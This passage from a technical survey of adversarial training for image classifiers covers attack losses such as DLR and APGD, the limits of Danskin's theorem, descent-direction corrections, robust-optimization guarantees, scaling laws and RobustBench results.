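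PGD maximizes cross-entropy, but an attacker usually wants a wrong answer. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) argues that this difference undermines adversarial training. The error is either 0 or 1 and has no useful gradient, so training replaces it with cross-entropy, a smooth upper bound on the error. Minimizing an upper bound also limits the error, but maximizing it need not increase the error.

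To put numbers on their example, suppose a network chooses among ten classes. One perturbation leads it to give the correct class a probability of 0.11, one wrong class 0.09 and the other eight 0.10 each. Another leads it to give the correct class 0.49 and a single wrong class 0.51. The first leaves the answer correct, with a cross-entropy of −ln 0.11, or about 2.21. The second causes an error, with a cross-entropy of about 0.71. An attacker who maximizes cross-entropy chooses the first and misses the adversarial example, even with a perfect search.

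Robey and colleagues therefore give the attacker another goal. For each wrong class j, let M_j be the network's score for j minus its score for the correct class. A positive M_j means an error. The attacker looks for the perturbation and the wrong class that together make M_j as large as possible:

max over j ≠ y and δ in S of [ f_j(x + δ) − f_y(x + δ) ]

If the maximum is positive, the perturbation that attains it is an adversarial example; otherwise, no perturbation in S causes an error. This restates the attacker's problem exactly. In practice, the attacker runs a separate gradient search for each wrong class and keeps the best perturbation. The learner then minimizes cross-entropy on it. The players no longer optimize the same quantity, so the game, unlike Wald's, is not zero-sum.

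The argument is strongest for measuring robustness. It doesn't apply with two classes, because cross-entropy then depends only on the margin and both goals lead to the same perturbation. With more classes, an attack that maximizes cross-entropy can miss errors, which makes the reported robust accuracy too high.

The claim that the usual training objective "voids all guarantees" is too strong. A network that misclassifies an example must assign the correct class a probability of at most one half, so its cross-entropy is at least ln 2, about 0.69. If the largest cross-entropy over S is lower than that, no perturbation in S can cause an error. Likewise, an average worst-case loss of 0.069 would leave at most 10% of examples open to attack. The bound requires the true maximum, which PGD does not supply, and it is uninformative once the average exceeds 0.69. Robey and colleagues do show that training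 on the points that maximize cross-entropy can direct effort to images the network still classifies correctly.

Their attack can still miss the maximum of each M_j, because it uses gradient search and each M_j is a nonconcave function of the perturbation. The number of searches also grows with the number of classes. They report that the attack matches AutoAttack, a widely used combination of attacks from 2020, on CIFAR-10. They also report that training with their attack avoids robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack gets worse on new images while it continues to improve on the training images.

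### Attack design in 2025 and 2026

Recent attacks keep the gradient steps and the projection, and change what the steps maximize. A standard tool is APGD, the version of PGD in AutoAttack, which adjusts its step size automatically. Besides cross-entropy, it can use the difference of logits ratio, or DLR. Logits are a network's raw scores before it turns them into probabilities. DLR takes the highest wrong score minus the correct score, and divides by the gap between the largest and the third-largest score:

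DLR = (highest wrong score − correct score) / (largest score − third-largest score)

If the correct class scores 5 and the next two score 4 and 1, DLR is −1/4. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves it at −1/4, so such rescaling cannot mask the gradient as it does with cross-entropy.

APGD also has a targeted version, which tries several wrong classes in turn. It finds more adversarial examples but takes much longer. In April 2026, Al-Najjar and Jelasity presented an alternative that needs less computation in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*. Their attack starts with cross-entropy and then switches to DLR. The best variant adds a few early steps that push the image away from an unlikely class, so that the search doesn't spend later steps on it. They tested the attack on robust networks of one design, with a limit of 8/255 and 100 steps.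 The table gives the networks' accuracy under each attack.

| Data set | Classes | APGD with cross-entropy | Combined attack | Targeted APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 70.28% | 67.44% | 67.29% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 10 | 68.27% | 64.72% | 64.02% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 44.06% | 38.94% | 38.81% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 37.43% | 31.40% | 31.28% |

On CIFAR-10, the combined attack took 275 seconds, the cross-entropy attack 272 and the targeted attack 1,938. The combined attack's extra errors therefore come from a better objective, not more computation. The order of the losses also matters, since starting with DLR and switching to cross-entropy left 69.55% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

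These figures are evidence against inferring "robust to all first-order attacks" from "robust to PGD". All three attacks use only gradients, yet the choice of loss changes the measured accuracy by about three to six percentage points. Strictly, this does not contradict the 2017 conjecture, which concerned higher maxima of the same loss, because these attacks maximize something else. It does contradict the strong form of the promise that a network will be robust to every attack that relies on gradients. The gap is widest for the two data sets with the most classes, as the example by Robey and colleagues would suggest, but four networks trained on different data are too few to establish a trend.

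Other researchers combine objectives at once instead of in sequence. Al-Najjar and Jelasity cite MOS-Attack (2025), which treats several losses as one multi-objective problem. Adding attacks to a test can lower a network's measured robust accuracy but cannot raise it.

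## Updating the model and the limits of Danskin's theorem

Once an attack such as PGD has perturbed the images, training takes a gradient step in θ that treats the perturbations as constants, although the worst perturbations may change when θ does. Mądry and colleagues justified this with a theorem by John Danskin. The theorem is correct, but they drew a false conclusion from it, and at least one later paper repeated the mistake.

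### Holding the perturbation fixed

For a single example, let g(θ, δ) be the loss under perturbation δ, and let φ(θ) be the largest value of g over all δ in S. Let δ* be a perturbation that attains this maximum at the current parameters. The difference φ(θ) − g(θ, δ*) is never negative, because φ is a maximum. It is zero at the current θ, so the current θ minimizes it. If φ and g both have a gradient in θ there, the gradient of the difference is zero, so the two gradients are equal.

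Economists call results of this kind envelope theorems. *Assisting the Adversary to Improve GAN Training* (2020), a paper on image-generating networks trained against an adversary, extends a 2002 envelope theorem by Paul Milgrom and Ilya Segal to any number of parameters.

For example, let g(θ, δ) = θδ − δ²/2, with a single parameter θ and δ between −1 and 1. At θ = 0.6, the worst perturbation is 0.6 and the loss is 0.18. If θ falls to 0.5, the worst perturbation becomes 0.5 and the loss becomes 0.125. Holding δ at 0.6 gives 0.12 instead, so ignoring the change in δ causes an error of only 0.005. A step a tenth as long would make the error a hundredth as large.

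For a linear classifier, the worst-case margin is y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖₁, and its derivative with respect to a nonzero weight w_j is yx_j − ε sign(w_j). Perturbing pixel j by −yε sign(w_j) and holding that perturbation fixed while differentiating gives the same derivative. When w_j is zero, ε|w_j| has a kink, and no allowed change to pixel j affects the margin.

### What Danskin proved

Danskin published his theorem in a 1966 paper and in a 1967 book, *The Theory of Max-Min and Its Application to Weapons Allocation Problems*. In these problems, one side distributes its weapons, then the opponent chooses the most damaging reply, as an attacker does once a network's parameters are fixed. Mądry and colleagues call the theorem a classic but give no reference for it in an early version of their paper.

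The theorem makes three assumptions:

- S is nonempty and compact, which for a set of perturbations means closed and bounded.
- For every δ in S, g has a gradient with respect to θ.
- This gradient varies continuously as θ and δ change.

Neither convexity in θ nor concavity in δ is necessary. Under these assumptions φ may have kinks, but it has a definite rate of change as θ starts to move in any direction h:

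φ′(θ; h) = max over the worst perturbations δ of h · ∇g(θ, δ)

Here ∇g is the gradient of the loss g with respect to the model parameters θ. Several perturbations may tie for the largest loss. As θ moves, their losses separate, and the maximum loss φ follows the one that rises fastest or falls slowest. If only one perturbation gives the largest loss, φ has a gradient, which equals ∇g at that perturbation.

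### The false corollary

In an appendix, Mądry and colleagues derive a corollary for ties. It states that the negative gradient at any worst perturbation, if nonzero, is a descent direction, meaning that φ falls as θ starts to move that way. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample in which a step in this direction raises the worst-case loss at any learning rate.

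If h is the nonzero gradient of the loss at one worst perturbation, Danskin's formula gives φ′(θ; h) ≥ h·h > 0, so the worst-case loss φ rises along h. Mądry and colleagues mistakenly infer that φ falls along −h. That would follow if φ had a gradient at θ, because its rates of change along h and −h would then be equal in size and opposite in sign. But if φ has a kink at θ, it can rise in both directions.

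The simplest case is in *Mathematics of Data*, lecture slides by Cevher (2023), a co-author of Latorre's paper. The largest value of θδ for δ between −1 and 1 is |θ|. At θ = 0 every δ gives the same value, and choosing δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1. A descent step then moves θ to the left, which raises |θ| above zero. No step could lower |θ|, because θ = 0 is already the minimum.

With two parameters, the corollary can fail where improvement is possible. Suppose an attacker has two perturbations, which cause these losses:

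- A causes a loss of 1 + θ₁, whose gradient is (1, 0).
- B causes a loss of 1 − 2θ₁ + θ₂, whose gradient is (−2, 1).

At θ = (0, 0) both losses are 1. The table shows how fast each one changes as θ moves in four directions.

| Step against | Direction | Loss under A | Loss under B | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of A | (−1, 0) | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| Gradient of B | (2, −1) | +2 | −5 | +2 |
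| Average of the two | (0.5, −0.5) | +0.5 | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| Shortest combination | (−0.1, −0.3) | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Training on A alone, on B alone, or on both with equal weight raises the worst loss. The last row comes from the convex hull of the two gradients, which is the set of all their weighted averages. The shortest vector in the hull is 0.7 × (1, 0) + 0.3 × (−2, 1) = (0.1, 0.3), and a step in the opposite direction lowers both losses.

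A small step against the gradient at one tied perturbation is sure to lower the worst loss if that gradient has a positive inner product with the gradient at every tied perturbation. Here the inner product of (1, 0) and (−2, 1) is −2, so this condition fails.

The original argument works when both optimizations have the same goal. *A Tale of Evil Twins* (2019) applies it to an attacker who alters both an input and a model to make a single loss small. The inner problem is then a minimum, and the rate of change along −h is the smallest value of −h·∇g over the tied inputs. This value is at most −h·h, so one minimizer is enough. In adversarial training, the inner problem is a maximum, and a single tied perturbation gives no such bound. *Robust Large-Margin Learning in Hyperbolic Space* (2020) still repeats the claim that Danskin's theorem makes the gradient at a maximizer a valid descent direction.

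### Why training can still make progress

Under Danskin's assumptions, φ has a gradient at almost every θ, and the corollary is true wherever the gradient exists and isn't zero. A randomly chosen θ would therefore almost never be a counterexample. But minimizing a maximum tends to produce ties, because training lowers the largest loss until another loss matches it. Near a tie, a step in a descent direction helps only if it is short. At θ = (0.01, 0), perturbation A alone gives the largest loss, but a step against its gradient lowers the worst loss only if the step is shorter than 0.015. A step of 0.1 raises the worst loss from 1.01 to 1.18.

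Steps that individually raise the loss can still lower it together. Starting at (0, 0), suppose training always uses the worse perturbation, begins with A, and multiplies each gradient by 0.1:

| Step | Perturbation used | θ after the step | Worst loss after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | (−0.1, 0) | 1.2 |
| 2 | B | (0.1, −0.1) | 1.1 |
| 3 | A | (0, −0.1) | 1.0 |
| 4 | A | (−0.1, −0.1) | 1.1 |
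| 5 | B | (0.1, −0.2) | 1.1 |
| 6 | A | (0, −0.2) | 1.0 |
| 7 | A | (−0.1, −0.2) | 1.0 |
| 8 | B | (0.1, −0.3) | 1.1 |
| 9 | A | (0, −0.3) | 1.0 |
| 10 | A | (−0.1, −0.3) | 0.9 |

Training used A seven times and B three times, the same proportions as in the shortest combination. Ten steps in the direction opposite to that combination, also multiplied by 0.1, would have ended at the same point and lowered the worst loss at each step.

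For convex losses, this has a general explanation. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), which Mądry co-wrote, states a version of Danskin's theorem that assumes g is convex in θ. The gradient at any worst perturbation is then a subgradient, the slope of a plane that touches φ at the current θ and is never above φ. A short enough step against a subgradient brings θ closer to the minimum, even if the loss rises. Subgradient methods with suitably shrinking steps therefore converge without lowering the loss at every step. *Decentralized Adversarial Training over Graphs* (2023) relies on this property to train a group of connected agents by stochastic subgradient steps.

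Averaging over many examples also helps. The function |θ − x| has a kink at θ = x, but its average over all x between −1 and 1 is the smooth function (1 + θ²)/2 for θ in the same range. If only a tiny share of a large data set has tied perturbations at a given θ, those examples have little effect on the total gradient. Neither argument guarantees that a deep network will converge, since its loss isn't convex in θ and its training set is finite.

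### Danskin's descent direction

Latorre and colleagues correct the update with a method they call Danskin's Descent Direction, or DDi. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, describe how it works:

1. Run PGD from several starting points to get several perturbed versions of the batch.
2. Compute the gradient of the average loss in θ for each version.
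3. Find the weighted average of these gradients that has the smallest length.
4. Divide this average by its length and take a step against it.

In tests on CIFAR-10, training was more stable than with PGD. Robustness also increased faster early in training, a result Latorre and colleagues report for networks with smooth activation functions and no batch normalization, a common technique that rescales a layer's values using their mean and spread over the current batch. Standard PGD training still did better on networks that combine batch normalization with ReLU, the function max(0, u). Latorre and colleagues say that current theory can't explain this. Cevher says in his slides that the lack of descent doesn't seem to matter in practice.

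Batch normalization creates another gap between theory and practice. When it uses statistics from the current batch, altering one image also changes the loss on the others, so the worst perturbation for each image can no longer be found independently.

In his doctoral thesis, *Robust Training and Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Latorre Gomez (2023) calls the method the "first theoretically correct descent method" for adversarial training. Its correctness depends on step 1. If PGD misses a worst perturbation, the shortest combination can still raise the loss under that perturbation, just as training on A raises the loss under B.

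The geometry is much older. Vladimir Dem'yanov and Vasilii Malozemov's *Introduction to Minimax*, published in English in 1974, finds the direction of steepest descent for a maximum of several functions from the point of a convex hull closest to the origin. In robust optimization, the 2010 algorithm by Bertsimas, Nohadani and Teo also moves away from all the worst cases it has found. DDi may only resemble these methods, but optimization researchers knew long before 2017 that one worst case is not enough to determine a descent direction.

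Raina and colleagues, who include Cevher, found a problem with step 4 when they applied DDi to text classifiers. They trained a language model to tell positive film reviews from negative ones and attacked it by replacing words. Accuracy under attack was 20.4% with ordinary training and 61.1% with DDi. But the DDi model's average confidence was 99.97%, which left the attack with almost no signal to follow. The attacker then divided the model's scores by a constant to lower its confidence to a sensible level, searched for new attacks, and tried them on the original model. Accuracy fell to 23.1%. Standard PGD training without normalized gradients gave 26.7%.

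The normalization in step 4 caused the overconfidence. Ordinary training with normalized gradients had a similar effect, while DDi without normalization did not. These results don't establish whether the gains on CIFAR-10 have the same cause, because text attacks and image attacks search differently.

*Revisiting Outer Optimization in Adversarial Training* finds that gradients are larger and more variable in adversarial training than in ordinary training. This slows stochastic gradient descent with momentum, the usual method for the outer step. Momentum adds part of the previous step to each new one. The paper proposes controlling how much each example contributes to the batch gradient.

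### Kinks and approximate maxima

Danskin's theorem also assumes that the loss has a continuous gradient in θ. Networks with ReLU break this assumption, as do those with max-pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values. Mądry and colleagues reply that the discontinuities have measure zero, so training will never encounter one. This is reasonable for ordinary training, where the images do not depend on θ. In adversarial training, however, the attacker chooses δ after seeing θ, and the worst δ can fall on a discontinuity for a whole range of parameters.

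Suppose g(θ, δ) = δ − 2 max(0, δ − θ), with θ and δ both between −0.3 and 0.3. As δ increases, g rises until δ = θ and then falls. The worst perturbation is therefore δ = θ, where g has a kink, and φ(θ) = θ. Lowering θ would lower the worst loss at a rate of 1. But machine-learning software usually sets the slope of max(0, u) at u = 0 to zero, so it returns a gradient of 0 with respect to θ, and θ doesn't move. If δ is slightly larger than θ, the gradient is 2.

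*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) draws on earlier work that extended Danskin's theorem to functions with kinks. The extended version still requires at least one exact maximizer, and a ReLU example in the paper shows that a suboptimal perturbation can give a zero gradient and stop training.

PGD may also miss the maximum without stopping at a kink. In the example with two perturbations, at θ = (0.1, 0), the loss is 1.1 under A and 0.8 under B. If the attack returns B, a step of 0.1 against its gradient moves θ to (0.3, −0.1) and raises the worst loss from 1.1 to 1.3.

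Mądry and colleagues answer that a local maximum is the true maximum over some smaller region S′ around it. Danskin's theorem applied to S′ then shows that the step makes progress against an attacker limited to that region. If δ is an adversarial example, the step lowers the loss at that example.

This defence is too weak because it holds automatically for a region containing a single perturbation. It would therefore also justify training on FGSM examples, which can leave a network defenceless against PGD. Reducing the loss at the chosen point helps only if the attack keeps finding points that are nearly the worst in all of S, and whether it does is an empirical question.

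*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), which describes training networks against several norms at once, acknowledges that Danskin's theorem doesn't strictly apply when PGD solves the inner problem inexactly. It relies instead on the fact that adversarial training works well in practice. Mądry and colleagues also rely on experiments, in which the loss on perturbed images fell steadily during training.

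### Guarantees for convex problems

Robust optimization has methods with proofs for the whole min-max problem. Shaham and colleagues cited one in 2015, *Oracle-Based Robust Optimization via Online Learning* by Ben-Tal, Hazan, Koren and Mannor. The method assumes an "oracle", a routine that solves the original problem for any fixed data. In each round of the gradient version, the opponent takes a projected gradient step towards data that violate the constraints, and the oracle then finds a decision that satisfies them for the current data. After T rounds, the algorithm returns the average of the decisions.

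The proof has three steps:

1. The theory of online learning, which studies repeated decisions against changing conditions, shows that over all the rounds the opponent's gradient steps do almost as well as the best fixed data chosen in hindsight. The average shortfall is proportional to 1/√T.
2. The oracle satisfied the constraints in every round, so no fixed data can violate them by more than this shortfall on average over the rounds.
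3. If the constraints are convex in the decision, the average decision violates them by no more than the individual decisions do on average.

Halving the error therefore takes four times as many calls to the oracle. The first step requires constraints that are concave in the data, and the third requires convexity in the decision. Neural networks lack both properties. For instance, averaging the parameters of two networks doesn't average their predictions.

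The opponent takes small steps and the decision-maker solves a complete problem each time, unlike in adversarial training. Balcan and colleagues proved that alternating training may never converge when each player makes its best reply to the other's last move and the defender keeps only the latest classifier. In the earlier game with two classifiers and two attacks, such replies cycle forever, but each classifier appears half the time. Averaging helps because choosing between the two classifiers with equal probability is the defender's best strategy.

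### Approximate oracles and nonconvex losses

*Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives* (2017), by Chen, Lucier, Singer and Syrgkanis, drops the convexity assumption and allows a weaker oracle. The goal is to minimize the largest of m losses, such as a network's average loss under each of m kinds of image corruption. In each round, the algorithm gives more weight to the objectives with high losses, and the oracle finds a solution whose weighted loss is within a factor α of the lowest possible.

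After T rounds, the algorithm returns one of the solutions it found, chosen at random. That solution's expected loss on the worst objective is at most α times the best achievable value, plus an error proportional to √(ln m / T). Replacing the random choice with a single solution is NP-hard in general. But for many learning problems, averaging the models' predictions works, for the same reason as with cross-entropy.

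Chen and colleagues applied the method to neural networks that recognise corrupted characters, using ordinary training as the oracle. The guarantee then depends on α, which nobody knows how to establish for a deep network. Their opponent also picks one corruption for the whole data set, like Wald's Nature, whereas an attacker picks a perturbation for each image. Giving each example its own set of weights would solve this if there were few possible perturbations, but the maximum-norm box around an MNIST image has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners. The error term would still be manageable, since the logarithm of this number is only about 543, but the algorithm couldn't store a weight for every corner.

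### Hardness of the general problem

Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis proved in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (2020) that no efficient gradient method can solve every smooth min-max problem under linear constraints, even approximately and locally. A solution in this sense is a pair of choices from which neither player can gain much by a small move. Such a pair always exists if the moves are small enough, but finding one is PPAD-complete. This makes it as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium in a general game, and no efficient algorithm is known for either problem.

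Another proven limit doesn't depend on any unproven assumption about computation. On a min-max problem, an algorithm that can only evaluate the function and its gradient may need a number of evaluations that grows exponentially with the dimension, the required precision, or the function's steepness and curvature. In ordinary minimization of a smooth function, gradient descent can find a point with a nearly zero gradient in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the precision.

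The result doesn't directly cover adversarial training. In the proof, one player's choice can change what the other is allowed to do, whereas the limit ε on a perturbation is the same for every θ. The proof also concerns the hardest functions, which may not resemble the loss of a network on photographs. And a defender who publishes a model only needs a low φ(θ), not a pair of choices that neither side would change.

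## Network size, computation and measured robustness

Hardness results don't determine how low a real network's worst-case loss can go, so researchers have had to measure it. Choosing a model's size was rarely an issue for the linear classifiers of the 2000s, because the number of features fixed the number of weights. It became an issue when Mądry and colleagues trained networks of different sizes with PGD.

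### Capacity in the 2017 experiments

A network's capacity is the range of functions it can compute, which grows with its number of units. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues started with a network whose first two layers had 2 and 4 filters (small patterns of weights that it applies at every position in an image), then kept doubling its size. Small networks could learn to recognise unaltered digits, but under PGD training with ε = 0.3 they gave the same answer for every image. As the networks grew, their loss on the perturbed images fell.

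Robustness can require more capacity. Suppose two positive examples lie at (0, 0) and (4, 4), and a negative example lies at (3, 1). The line x₁ − x₂ = 1 separates them, but each point is only 0.5 from it in the maximum norm, and no other line has a larger margin. The negative example is 3 away from both positive ones, so a curved boundary could withstand perturbations of any size ε below 1.5. If ε is 1, a linear classifier can be robust on at most two of the three examples, which is no better than always answering "positive".

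On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues compared a standard network with one ten times wider, using perturbations of at most 8/255.

| Network | Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy against 20 steps of PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Ordinary | 92.7% | 0.8% |
| Simple | PGD | 79.4% | 43.7% |
| Wide | Ordinary | 95.2% | 3.5% |
| Wide | PGD | 87.3% | 45.8% |

The extra width raised the PGD-trained network's robust accuracy by only 2.1 points, but raised its accuracy on unaltered images (clean accuracy) by 7.9 points. The main benefit of width was therefore to reduce the loss of clean accuracy from PGD training, which was 13.3 points in the simple network and 7.9 points in the wide one. Width without adversarial training gave almost no protection.

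The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues did much better, with 98.8% accuracy on unaltered digits and 89.3% under the strongest attack.

*Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) disputes the claim that capacity improves robustness, because the robust MNIST network leaves most of its first-layer filters unused. It argues that spare capacity is a liability, and cites an earlier finding that a very simple, well-regularized classifier is unaffected by adversarial examples. The unused filters show that the finished network needs little of its first layer. But when Mądry and colleagues tried building the same features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled the network on every test image. Training may need more capacity to find a robust solution than the solution uses.

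### The cost of the attack steps

A training update that uses a k-step attack takes k gradients with respect to the images and one with respect to the parameters, about k + 1 times as many as an ordinary update. Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps for CIFAR-10 and 40 for MNIST, so each update took 8 and 41 gradients, respectively.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that the usual 10-step attack multiplies the arithmetic in an update by 9, not 11. One reason is that an attack step does not need the gradient for the parameters. If running the network forward takes 1 unit of arithmetic and each kind of gradient takes another, an ordinary update takes 3 units and an attack step takes 2. Ten attack steps and an update then take 23 units, or 7.7 ordinary updates. Their training loss, TRADES, also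 processes the unaltered image, which could account for the rest.

The convex programs of the 2000s had a different limitation, since their size grew with the number of examples. Globerson and Roweis considered about a million variables feasible, but the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, with 3,072 numbers each, would require about 154 million. PGD training discards each batch's perturbations after the update, so its memory use doesn't grow with the number of images. Unlike the convex programs, it provides no proof that the solution is optimal.

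### Retesting with AutoAttack

By 2020, stronger attacks had broken many published defences. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, blamed part of the problem on researchers who tested their own defences using PGD with a poorly chosen step size. They proposed AutoAttack, which runs four attacks without any settings to adjust:

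- APGD with cross-entropy.
- APGD aimed at nine wrong classes in turn, using a version of the DLR loss.
- FAB, which looks for the closest image that the network misclassifies.
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and so can expose gradient masking.

APGD starts with a step size of 2ε, the full width of the perturbation set, and checks its progress at fixed iterations. In a 100-iteration run, the first checks come after iterations 22, 41 and 57. APGD halves the step size and returns to the best point found so far if fewer than three quarters of the iterations since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving.

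Croce and Hein retested more than 50 models from 35 papers. AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for all but two models, and for 13 the drop was more than 10%. Changing the attack's loss lowered measured accuracy more than adapting its step size did. For models trained against the maximum norm, average robust accuracy under cross-entropy was 54.84% with the best fixed-step version of PGD and 54.00% with APGD, which adapts its step size. Under the DLR loss, it was 50.47% with fixed-step PGD and 48.53% with APGD.

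PGD training held up well on RobustBench, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues has a robust accuracy of 44.04% there, compared with 45.8% in their own test. Its clean accuracy also differs slightly, so the two figures may come from different copies of the network. Four other defences on the leaderboard have a robust accuracy below 2%.

### Generated images and the 2026 leaderboard

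In April 2026, the leading CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench was the largest one from the 2024 study by Bartoldson and colleagues, with a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%. A modified version scored 75.28% against AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to the modification reduced this to 73.10%, so the modified network ranked second.

Much of the progress since 2017 came from training on more images. The best listed network trained without added images has a robust accuracy of 58.09%. The following RobustBench entries all use the WideResNet-70-16 architecture, though their training methods also differ.

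| Images added to CIFAR-10 | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2020 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| Photographs from elsewhere | 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 1 million generated images | 2021 | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| 100 million generated images | 2021 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 50 million images from a better generator | 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

In 2021, training with a hundred times as many generated images raised measured robustness by about two points. In 2023, half as many images from a better generator, together with other changes to the training, raised it by more than four points.

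Robust accuracy is lower on harder data sets. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the leading network on RobustBench in April 2026 had a clean accuracy of 75.22% and a robust accuracy of 42.66%.

In September 2026, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* reported 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a partly random network trained without adversarial training. The test used a version of AutoAttack that averages gradients over 20 random draws. The developers evaluated the network themselves, and their figure isn't comparable with the leaderboard's.

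### Scaling laws

In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023), Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues found that extra computation improves adversarial training less than it improves ordinary training. They also had trouble reproducing some of the leading methods exactly.

Bartoldson and colleagues then fitted a formula for the loss under attack. With N parameters and D training images of a given quality, it is:

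loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

The constants A, B, α, β and E come from fitting the formula to networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters, trained on 5 million to 100 million generated images. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited data. Both B and E fall as the images become more realistic. In one version of the fit, the best use of 100 times more computation is a network about 9 times larger, trained on about 11 times more images.

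By this formula, the previous record holder was too large for its data. With the same amount of training computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a smaller network (79 million parameters instead of 267 million) on more images and raised robust accuracy from 70.69% to 71.59%. The 2018 objection was therefore partly right, since capacity can be wasted when there are too few images to train it.

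They also predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors available in 2024. Their best network used more than 10²¹ operations, so they are extrapolating by a factor of up to a billion, and the prediction can only be a rough guide. Even so, it is a strong reason not to rely on computation alone to solve the problem.

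Other scaling studies measure robustness differently. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) finds that a tenfold increase in parameters lowers the success rate of attacks by about 13 percentage points, largely regardless of how the network was trained. But that figure is an average over random noise, masks and image corruptions, which are much weaker than perturbations fitted to each network. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) studies networks with provable robustness and finds that adding data eventually stops helping if the network stays the same size.

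The min-max objective is not specific to images, but it is harder to apply to language models. A word can't be changed by a small amount the way a pixel can, so an attacker has to replace words, as in the film-review test of DDi, or perturb the lists of numbers that represent them inside the model. Bartoldson and colleagues also point to researchers who doubt that making such models robust is practical, or even possible, when ordinary training already takes so much computation. If ten attack steps also made each update of a language model take nine times as much computation, training one robust model would take as much as training nine ordinary ones.

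### Images that no longer match their labels

The min-max objective assumes that no allowed perturbation changes what an image shows. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this on the 2,629 CIFAR-10 images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three team members and the language model GPT-4 classified the altered images.

Assuming people classify the remaining 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy over the whole test set is 90.46%. This is close to the level where the scaling formula predicts networks will stop improving. The team judged 727 of the altered images invalid because too few of the four people classifying them could recognise the original class. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people made the same mistake, such as seeing the same wrong animal. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%.

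Three people from the same research team are a very small sample. The comparison also favours humans, because AutoAttack fitted the perturbations to the network and not to the participants. Even so, the study suggests that a limit of 8/255 is too large for some of these tiny images. The problem was easy to miss because ordinary networks fail under perturbations that look like static, whereas an attacker may have to change what the picture appears to show to fool a robust network.

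### What robustness was supposed to do for new data

Before deep networks, researchers in robust optimization were more optimistic about how robustness affects accuracy. In *Robustness and Generalization*, Xu and Mannor (2010) argue that robustness explains why learning works. They take the idea from robust optimization, citing Ben-Tal and Nemirovski as well as Bertsimas and Sim.

They divide the space of possible labelled examples into K cells. A learning algorithm is robust in their sense if, whenever a new example falls in the same cell as a training example, the two losses differ by at most a. If no loss can exceed M, then with probability at least 1 − p the average loss on new data differs from the average loss on n training examples by at most:

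a + M √( (2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/p)) / n )

With 100 cells, 10,000 examples, M = 1 and p = 0.05, the second term of the bound is 0.12. For images, the number of cells is enormous, as it is in Xu and colleagues' proof for support vector machines, so the bound is useless. Xu and Mannor also prove that a weaker form of robustness is necessary and sufficient for the training loss to approach the loss on new data as the number of examples grows. Neither result implies that training against larger perturbations will lower the error on a particular data set.

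On CIFAR-10 it does the opposite. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) compares the two kinds of training:

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Training images, unaltered | 100% | 100% |
| Test images, unaltered | 95.2% | 87.3% |
| Training images, under attack | – | 100% |
| Test images, under attack | 3.5% | 45.8% |

Adversarial training widens the gap between training and test accuracy on unaltered images from 4.8 to 12.7 percentage points. The network has enough capacity to fit the perturbed training data, since it withstands attacks on every training image, but it fails under attack on more than half of the test images. The same paper constructs a convex problem in which adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs even though the best possible predictor is both accurate and robust. Accuracy falls in that problem because there are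 too few training examples, not because of poor optimization or a conflict between accuracy and robustness.

Robustness can improve clean accuracy when new inputs lie close to training examples. This may be why Goodfellow's and Shaham's groups saw slightly better clean accuracy on MNIST, where digits of the same class look similar. Photographs vary far more, and a network can be stable around every training image without being stable around a new one.

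### Overfitting under attack

Training for longer rarely does much harm in ordinary deep learning, but Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that it can make adversarially trained networks less robust. On CIFAR-10, robust test error fell sharply when they first reduced the learning rate, then rose for the rest of training, while the loss on perturbed training images kept falling. The table gives the robust error under maximum-norm attacks, with a limit of 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for the other datasets.

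| Data set | Lowest error during training | Error at the end |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 62.7% | 85.5% |

Unlike the sudden collapse in single-step training, this robust overfitting occurs even though the attack used in training still works.

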